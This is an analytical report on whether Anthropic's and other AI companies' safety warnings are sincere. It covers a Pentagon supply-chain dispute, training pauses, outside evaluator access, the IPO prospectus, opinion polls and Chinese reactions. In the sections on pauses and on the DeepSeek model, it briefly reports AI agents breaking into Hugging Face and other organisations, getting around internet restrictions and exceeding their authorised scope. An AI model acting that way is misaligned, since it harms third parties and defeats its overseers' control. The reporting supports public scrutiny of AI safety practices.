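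On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the California case concerned a law about adversaries and sabotage, while the Washington case concerned a broader one covering "any person" able to disrupt a system. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not apply to a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly.

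The contract was worth about 4 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. The label could cost more, because it also affects sales to contractors. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that its public positions on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and unfavourable visa decisions, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico.

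Outsiders can verify the refusal because both sides described it in court. An opportunist might have refused at first to please customers and staff, but would have had good reason to settle once the government threatened the label. The dispute is therefore the best evidence in Anthropic's favour. But it concerns the company's principles about surveillance and its view that current models are too unreliable to choose targets. It shows that Anthropic will make sacrifices for some of its principles, but is only indirect evidence that the company believes its own warnings about losing control of AI.

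### Pauses after incidents

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September another agent got around restrictions on internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI responded with a wider pause, covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models.

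On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses delayed both companies in a close race, although outsiders could not check how much work had stopped. An opportunist would probably have paused too, because a second break-in could have brought lawsuits and lost customers. California did sue OpenAI in November, and its attorney general said that Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. John Strand, who owns a security company, called models going rogue "an actual business risk" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers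 employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

The timing of the pauses is weak evidence for or against the companies' sincerity. Critics can fairly say that the pauses followed embarrassment, but a sincere company would also stop after discovering that its agents had attacked someone. A long pause before any public incident would have been more informative.

OpenAI probably lost more by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered clearly the best model available, so OpenAI gave up a chance to respond. The decision is evidence against the view that OpenAI will release anything to keep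 up with a competitor. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a defective product, and a company concerned only with profit might have held it back after the summer's incidents.

### Admitting outside evaluators

In September Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In October Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

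OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic's terms for METR differ considerably from OpenAI's terms for Apollo.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Material it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
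| Publication | No veto over findings; METR may publicly challenge redactions | Independent conclusions; OpenAI may limit the supporting evidence |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms for METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describe those for Apollo. Apollo can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised. It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

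Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Both statements appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The other arrangements are also limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, and Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

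Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not done what Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI linked the assessments to a voluntary White House agreement from later in September and did not mention Altman's pledge. By this standard, Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI has so far kept only part of its own.

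An opportunistic company would probably admit evaluators if it could control what they published. NDTV cites a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic became more open as negotiations continued. Giving up a veto over publication is better evidence of sincerity than announcing the scheme, because it exposes the company to findings it may not like.

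Anthropic still has some protection, because it chose its evaluator and six people can read only a limited amount. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of procedure. He advised treating the findings as those of a pilot.

### Broken promises and continued growth

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its plan for strengthening safeguards as its models become more capable. It once included a promise to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

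Anthropic had revised an earlier promise in a similar way. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it built a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when the company released Claude 4 Opus with third-level protections in May 2025, its policy still lacked the detailed warning tests promised for the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", that it had changed the system in October 2024, and that the current policy set out which capabilities would trigger the fourth level.

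A company that promises to pause gives up little until it has to keep the promise. An opportunistic company would want to drop the promise before then, but so might a sincere one that thought pausing alone would give the lead to less careful developers. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic makes a related argument in its prospectus, warning that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures and that its own may not fully make up for this.

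Every company in a race can use this argument to justify almost any amount of development. The February change is a good reason to give Anthropic's later promises less weight, though it does not prove that the company's concern is a pretext.

Amodei also promised in November, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety, and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Yet Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit evaluators even if other companies did not, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The two statements are compatible if Amodei meant that Anthropic would delay a particular model until it passed its tests,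 but they would conflict if a model kept failing its tests while competitors carried on.

Anthropic's financial commitments have made it more expensive for the company to slow down. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate. Many of these costs are fixed, while revenue depends on how much customers use the models.

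A company that favours pacing could still need more computing power to serve existing customers and to avoid falling behind if other developers refused to slow down. But according to Mowshowitz, the prospectus also presents using AI to build better AI as something Anthropic must achieve to keep up with competitors. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, objected that Anthropic was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while conceding that safety might not keep up. Anthropic's spending fits a sincere wish for coordinated pacing, but the company is not acting as though it expects pacing soon.

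### Warnings before the listing

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents on 1 June 2026 and announced it at the time (Anthropic, 2026), so Amodei published his September call for pacing while the company was preparing to sell shares. The November sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Critics who had called the essay marketing could then point to those proceeds as a very large benefit.

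The prospectus helps to test their charge, because Anthropic wrote it for investors. If predictions of catastrophe attracted buyers, the company should have featured them prominently there. The filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies going public commonly list many risks, as Jay Ritter, an expert on listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News. A company that leaves out a known danger also invites lawsuits from shareholders, so even an opportunist would have included those pages.

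Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic's public statements for years, thought the prospectus played down the danger. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated misaligned AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and understated the company's willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, Anthropic did not expect fear to help sell its shares. His reading also suggests that the company adjusts its message to its audience, which is a different reason to distrust it.

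Investors might even have seen Anthropic's safety mission as a drawback. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this could lead some investors to discount the stock. The company sold its shares at $83, above its projected range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50. This does not show that the mission helped, because Anthropic's revenue growth would attract investors to almost any company. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) reports that revenue for the first nine months of the year had risen from $2.5 billion to $33.2 billion.

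Anthropic's leaders were warning about AI long before 2026, so the listing cannot explain why they do it. It could still have affected when they spoke and how strongly. Their interest in the share price continued after November, because the co-founders generally cannot sell their shares for up to a year.

Anthropic's founders kept control of the company. Together they hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust. If Anthropic abandons a safety measure in future, the founders will find it hard to blame the shareholders.

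### Employees

Employees' motives need to be considered separately from their companies'. Employees know more about the models than outsiders do, but they do not set company strategy, and many have a lot of their own money at stake. In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, about two months before Amodei used nearly the same title.

Anyone can verify a signature, and signing may damage a person's standing with managers or future employers. The risk is smaller if the chief executive agrees, as Amodei evidently did. The letter is therefore moderate evidence that the signatories are sincere, and it weakens the argument that executives invented the concern for publicity.

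People who resign usually give up more. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September with a warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, meaning he had not yet earned the right to keep it. An opportunist would have waited, since it was widely known by then that Anthropic was preparing to list. Coxon's departure is strong evidence that he was sincere, but not that the company was. It is also weak evidence of what his colleagues think, because Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and those who believe they can make AI safer from inside have a reason to stay.

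Some of those who stay have promised to give shares away. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic grants employees special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they pledge to charity. Such a pledge is a real sacrifice and good evidence against personal greed. But employees who plan to donate their shares still want them to rise in value, so they too may be reluctant to believe that the company should slow down.

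### Putting a price on mixed motives

A company with mixed motives places some value on the principle itself, and its conduct can help outsiders estimate how much. Each sacrifice sets a minimum, because the company must have valued the principle at more than the cost of the sacrifice minus its benefit. Nobody can calculate the minimum set by Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon without knowing how much goodwill the refusal earned. Anthropic may also have misjudged the cost, for example by expecting to lose one contract and then being excluded from all military work.

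A sacrifice that a company declines should likewise set a maximum for v, though this inference is less secure. A company values a pause for the safety it would produce, and Anthropic maintains that pausing alone would produce little. Its refusal to promise an unconditional pause could therefore mean that it cares little about safety, or that it cares a great deal but thinks the pause would fail. A company's founders, employees and investors also want different things, so there may be no single v.

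The most useful test of Anthropic's motives would be whether it makes a sacrifice that follows from its own argument. Its policy makes pausing depend on whether it has a significant lead. If it had one, lacked adequate safeguards and paused before any incident had embarrassed it, opportunism would be a poor explanation. If it carried on instead, it could no longer justify doing so by pointing to less careful competitors. Outsiders would need to know that those circumstances had arisen, and METR's staff may be able to tell them about the safeguards.

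## What surveys and experiments show about how audiences judge motives

Few people who hear a warning about AI have read Anthropic's prospectus or the terms on which OpenAI gives evaluators access, so most judge the speaker on general impressions. Pollsters asked Americans about AI many times in 2026, but usually about whether they trusted AI companies, worried about the technology or wanted rules for it. The answers reveal little about perceived motives, since a person might distrust Sam Altman because she thinks he exaggerates the danger or because she thinks he is creating it.

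### Sincerity or marketing

Public First, a London research firm, asked about sincerity directly in a poll for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. It surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain), with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). It asked respondents whether employees of AI labs truly believe that AI will kill us all, or whether their warnings are a marketing strategy to draw attention to their products. In all six countries, more people chose sincerity than marketing, according to Dima's *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (2026). In the United States, people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 were more likely to choose marketing than those who voted for Kamala Harris.

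This question measures motive, but it concerns employees, and people may be more willing to believe a researcher than her chief executive. The timing probably helped too, since Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic earlier that month and the poll began the day after Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing. The question also offered no answer for people who see mixed motives, such as those who think that the staff are frightened and that the company is using their fear to sell its models.

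Respondents' views of the danger may also have shaped their answers. Between 55 and 65 per cent of respondents, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Someone who already sees that risk has little reason to look for a hidden motive behind a warning. The poll therefore can't show whether people believed the warnings because they found the speakers sincere, or found the speakers sincere because they already believed the warnings.

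CBS News (2026) and YouGov surveyed 2,064 American adults on 13–15 May, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. They asked, "Do you think AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use to...?" Respondents answered yes or no to each of four purposes.

| Purpose | All saying yes | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 77% | 75% |
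| Replace human workers with AI | 78% | 83% | 79% | 71% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% | 70% | 68% | 79% |
| Make tasks easier for people | 68% | 65% | 62% | 76% |

People could say yes to more than one motive. If 78 per cent think companies want power and 71 per cent think they want scientific progress, at least 49 per cent must think they want both. So about half of Americans or more see AI companies as having both selfish and public-spirited aims. But the question was about why companies promote AI, not about their warnings. Someone who thinks a company wants power could see its warnings as a bid for favourable rules, or could find them credible because a power-hungry company with a powerful technology is itself dangerous.

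Republicans viewed the companies more favorably than Democrats did on all four items, but Trump's voters were more likely than Harris's to dismiss the employees' warnings as marketing. If general suspicion of AI companies explained suspicion of their warnings, Democrats should have been more cynical in both polls. Republicans may object to the calls for regulation that usually follow warnings. The comparison is rough, since the polls were four months apart and one grouped people by party and the other by vote.

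### Distrust of the speaker, belief in the danger

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found that 45 per cent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. Another 29 per cent answered "not so much", and only 24 per cent had some or a lot of trust. The poll also found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

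At least 47 per cent of Americans must belong to both groups, distrusting the leaders of AI companies but sharing the concern that some of those leaders express. Their distrust has not led them to dismiss the danger, as it would if they assumed that a self-interested warning must be false. They may have learned of the danger from other people or from the summer's break-ins. Many may also distrust the leaders because they see them as building something dangerous.

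Elon Musk received a similar response in May, when Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) quoted to respondents his claim that the danger of AI is "much greater than the danger of nuclear warheads". His warnings impressed many of them, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. A respondent could think he was sincere and still not want him in charge.

Even a direct rating of trustworthiness combines several opinions. In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about "the leaders of major AI companies" as a group. A low rating could mean that a respondent thinks these leaders are dishonest, incompetent or indifferent to the public, or that the respondent distrusts powerful people in general. In the May poll by CBS News, 67 per cent thought government policy would not ensure AI is used appropriately.

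Many respondents also know too little about individual leaders to have an opinion of their motives. In a Morning Consult poll of 1,801 people, published in January by the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026), 44 per cent had no opinion of Altman, compared with 18 per cent for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Another 26 per cent viewed Altman favourably and 30 per cent unfavourably. When asked about a White House dinner for technology leaders, 42 per cent said such events let companies exert undue influence on policymakers. This comes close to a suspicion of regulatory capture, but the question was about access to politicians and did not mention warnings about AI.

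Most people also cannot easily check a warning themselves. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, just under half of American adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive humans, and the rest would have to rely on what others tell them.

Other polls from autumn 2026 measured worry about AI or opinions on how fast it should develop. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported three of them. No question in this table measures perceived motive.

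| Poll of American adults | Result | What the question measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September, 1,277 people (The Straits Times) | 73% worry that companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm | Worry about companies' conduct |
| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September (YouGov) | 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious | Worry about AI |
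| AP-NORC, October (Fortune) | 64% say AI is developing too fast | Opinion on pace |
| Quinnipiac University, 30 September | 86% support independent safety standards even if they slow development | Support for rules |

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of respondents had followed the news by 20 September that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Of all respondents, 55 per cent thought slowing down would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. This support is weak evidence that people thought the companies were sincere, because a person could want a slowdown either because Amodei had persuaded her or because she disliked data centres and did not care what he thought.

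The figures also depend heavily on wording. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026 and found that between 55 and 77 per cent of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, which would not be clear from asking only whether AI is moving too fast. Party differences vary with the wording too. Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call the risks "very serious". But when Public First asked about the destruction of humanity, the gap was 11 points, with 72 per cent of Harris voters and 61 per cent of Trump voters seeing at least a moderate risk, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

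### What the Chinese figures measure

KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In China, 69 per cent said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States (Wang 2026, *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*). A reader might conclude that the Chinese public is less inclined to believe warnings about AI, or more suspicious of the Americans who issue them.

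The question can't support either conclusion, because respondents were weighing the benefits and risks of AI as a whole. A Chinese engineer who uses AI every day might say that its benefits outweigh its risks and still think that Amodei is right about losing control of it. An American who fears for her job might say that the risks are greater and still consider his essay an advertisement. The survey also took place well before the incidents and appeals of 2026, which may have changed opinions in both countries.

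Wang, a human rights researcher, adds that outsiders shouldn't take Chinese acceptance of AI at face value. The state has censored articles that questioned its AI policy, and when the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised surveillance, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. People who rarely see criticism of AI may worry about it less, and some may be guarded with pollsters. But Wang also reports that Chinese people openly discuss job losses and scams, and that many users find the tools useful and affordable. Censorship is a reason to doubt the exact figure, but doesn't show that most Chinese respondents were hiding their fears.

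To measure suspicion of safety arguments, a pollster would have to ask Chinese respondents why Americans call for limits on AI, with possible answers including fear of the technology, commercial gain and a wish to hold China back. The pollster would also have to ask Americans the same question about Chinese calls for limits, or the pollster would be assuming that only one side is suspicious.

Chinese experts have said more in public. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three who are unusually vocal and therefore not representative of Chinese scientists in general. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, despite the proposal's American origin, but later said that the right response was to speed up defences. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai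 AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate.

Logogram thinks such statements are unlikely to be a show for foreigners, because most of them were in Chinese, often in speeches to domestic audiences, and were not promoted in English. That is good evidence against one kind of pretext, but it doesn't rule out others. Logogram suspects that some experts comment on safety to gain status as farsighted thinkers. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, the third scientist, also has a commercial interest, as chief scientist of a company that sells safeguards for AI systems. American critics would call that a conflict of interest in an Anthropic executive, and the same standard should apply to him.

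### Changing the name on the message

Researchers can use surveys to record whether people distrust a speaker, and experiments to measure how much the speaker's identity matters. In an experiment, they divide people into groups at random and give every group the same message, changing only the name attached to it. Any difference between the groups beyond chance must then come from the name.

The opinion research firm Engagious tested messages about AI in July and August 2026 on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions on a dial as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a first script that told participants to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the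 three men's warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer regarded the future risks as implausible fearmongering.

The result fits the idea that people find evidence they can check more persuasive than the word of someone with a stake in the issue. But the second script also differed in other ways, such as acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction and replacing a weak argument about AI making people dumber. Engagious gives no effect size and did not test the same warning attributed to an academic or official. It is therefore unclear from these sessions whether conservatives objected to the executives or found an appeal to authority weaker than a story.

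The focus groups also supported all six policies Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This is another reason not to treat support for AI rules as a sign that people believe the companies' warnings.

Psychologists have run better-controlled experiments on how people judge an adversary's proposals. Reactive devaluation means rating a proposal lower because an adversary made it. Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues demonstrated it during the Cold War by asking pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The researchers described the same plan each time but attributed it to different people.

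| Supposed author of the plan | Respondents who thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides equally |
|---|---|
| President Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Support for the plan was 36 points lower when it was attributed to Gorbachev than when it was attributed to neutral analysts, and only 10 points higher when it was attributed to Reagan. Some of the drop is reasonable, just as it is reasonable to give less weight to a witness who has a stake in the outcome. A Soviet leader was unlikely to propose a treaty that would harm his own country, so a pedestrian who knew little about missiles could sensibly treat his name as a clue about whom the plan favored.

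Ifat Maoz and colleagues tested reactions to real peace proposals in *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002). Israeli Jews rated a plan written by the Israeli government lower when they were told it came from the Palestinians than when they were told it came from their own government, even though they could judge its terms for themselves.

Amodei's call for pacing resembles these proposals because it would have rival countries accept limits together. The experiments suggest that Chinese readers would find such a plan less balanced if it were attributed to an American, and that American readers would react the same way to a Chinese plan. They don't suggest that either audience would doubt the danger. Stillinger and colleagues asked whom the arms plan favoured, and people who agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous could still disagree about that. For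 AI, reactive devaluation is therefore likely to affect how audiences judge the proposed remedy more than whether they believe the warning. Chinese objections to chip controls can be explained without it, since those controls openly restrict one side.

The effect may differ in size for Amodei. Those pedestrians were judging the leader of a superpower that had been their country's enemy for 40 years. Amodei is a businessman whom many people abroad may not recognise, and his own president has denounced him. A Chinese reader might see him as a representative of the United States, a company boss or a critic of the White House, and the experiments give no basis for predicting which.

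*Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges, 2014) reports five studies of how people judge motives in a conflict. Participants included 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. They thought their own side was motivated more by love of its own members than by hatred of the other side, and thought the opposite about the other side. The researchers call this motive attribution asymmetry. In AI policy, a similar bias would lead Americans to see American chip controls as protection and Chinese restrictions as hostility, and would lead Chinese observers to see the reverse.

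The analogy fits governments and parties better than companies. Waytz and colleagues asked about love and hatred between groups, whereas critics of AI companies usually allege greed or ambition. Americans also do not seem to regard their country's AI companies as part of their own side, since 78 per cent told CBS News that these companies want more power for themselves.

In the last of the five studies, the researchers offered Democrats and Republicans money for judging the other party's motives accurately, and the bias shrank. Some participants could evidently have been fairer without the money but had no reason to make the effort. Poll respondents who say a warning about AI is only marketing also lose nothing if they are wrong, so their suspicions may be less firm than they appear in polls.

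## Why Chinese critics read American safety arguments as containment

Chinese critics of Anthropic can cite its policy proposals as well as its nationality. Between January 2025 and September 2026, the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published four texts on AI policy that dealt with China. In all four they urged Washington to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers, but they called for new limits on American developers only in the last two. China's state newspapers conclude that the warnings of danger serve containment, a policy of holding back a rival country's development.

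### What Anthropic asked for

Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, DeepSeek claimed to have trained the model for $6 million, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. In ChinaTalk's interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei said he wrote the essay because people new to the subject had misread the event. He said models of a given quality were becoming roughly four times cheaper each year, so DeepSeek's low cost continued an existing trend. But he also called the arrival of a Chinese competitor at this level a milestone and "a matter of concern".

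Amodei's essay argued for export controls that the government enforces. He expected the most powerful models of 2026 and 2027 to need millions of chips, which China could not obtain if the controls held. America might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. He wrote that he wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. He was concerned about a hostile government with powerful AI, rather than AI that escapes human control. Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so it covers both dangers.

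Anthropic then applied this policy to its own customers. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. Testifying for Anthropic in the US Senate that December, Chhabra (2025) described access to chips and chipmaking tools as the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He also said AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first. These positions give foreigners good reason not to treat Anthropic as a neutral voice on AI.

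Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, Washington tightens its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In the other, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The measures Anthropic proposed to bring about the first future would not slow American developers. It asked the government to stop chip smuggling, close gaps in the rules on foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, penalise unauthorised distillation, and do more to promote American AI abroad.

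The paper does make a safety argument for these measures. Anthropic expects that in a close race, companies will release models without prudent testing and governments will avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. The paper also presents evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by the previous year. A US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about criminals misusing Chinese models, but they provide little evidence about whether Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of their models.

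Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposed both mandatory testing of frontier models and a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules and defend each other against hostile AI. Amodei hoped that the whole world would eventually join, but wrote that even without this the coalition would help democracies "contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression." Chinese critics could therefore point to containment as a stated aim of the policy.

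*We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. Amodei's requests for restraint at home came with several measures against China. Stan describes these measures, as does NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

| Request | Whom it would restrict | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with the access of employees | Frontier developers | Each company's consent, or a law; Anthropic committed itself at once |
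| Shared safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Developers in democratic countries | Agreement between companies, and government support where the law is an obstacle |
| No sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China | Chinese developers | Continued American controls |
| Action against chip smuggling and remote use of data centres outside China | Chinese developers | Stricter enforcement, and new rules on remote use |
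| Prevention of unauthorised distillation | Companies in authoritarian countries | Action by American companies and the government |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Both countries | An agreement, and a way of checking compliance |

Amodei warned of "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China took the lead, and he urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. He kept both aims that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he described his plan as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

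### How China replied

The Chinese government was more restrained than the country's newspapers. Asked about Amodei's essay at a press conference on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and that all parties should work together, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the remarks ABC News quotes, Guo criticised the effect of Amodei's words but did not accuse him of inventing the danger or using it to hide another purpose.

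It is less clear that the commerce ministry was replying to Amodei. Stan reports that it called his essay "further proof" that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". But the Associated Press story in The Korea Times presents the ministry's remarks as an answer to American security agencies, which had accused Chinese companies of malicious distillation a few days earlier. The Associated Press account is more plausible, since a ministry is more likely to cite a statement by American agencies as proof of American policy than a businessman's essay. If that account is right, the ministry was defending Chinese companies against a specific charge, and its remarks are not an official judgment of Amodei's motives.

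In an editorial, the Global Times, a state-run tabloid, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" presented as a rational statement about safety. According to the editorial, as quoted in Laurie Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, his true agenda was to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance. The newspaper accepted that people could lose control of AI, but argued that Amodei's remedy would increase the "risks of loss of control" by excluding China from innovation.

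China Daily, the Communist Party's English-language newspaper, called the essay and Sam Altman and Elon Musk's support for it a coordinated response to Chinese competition and to regulatory pressure from Washington. In passages quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the newspaper alleged that the response was meant to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. This combines the containment charge with American critics' charge of commercial self-interest. Yet the China Daily article also called for the two countries to cooperate where neither could manage the consequences of AI alone, and welcomed a planned dialogue between them.

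China Daily also compared the proposal to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", and said that a safety framework without China would not be global. Amodei's plan does have democracies agree on standards and limits before the step that involves China, although he wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order. But the plan does not exclude China, because its last step is an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

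Stan summarises more specific points from three Chinese analysts whom the Global Times interviewed. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal groundless and hostile, and said it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead over it. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. This establishes that the company has an interest in the outcome, which is a more modest claim than the newspaper's.

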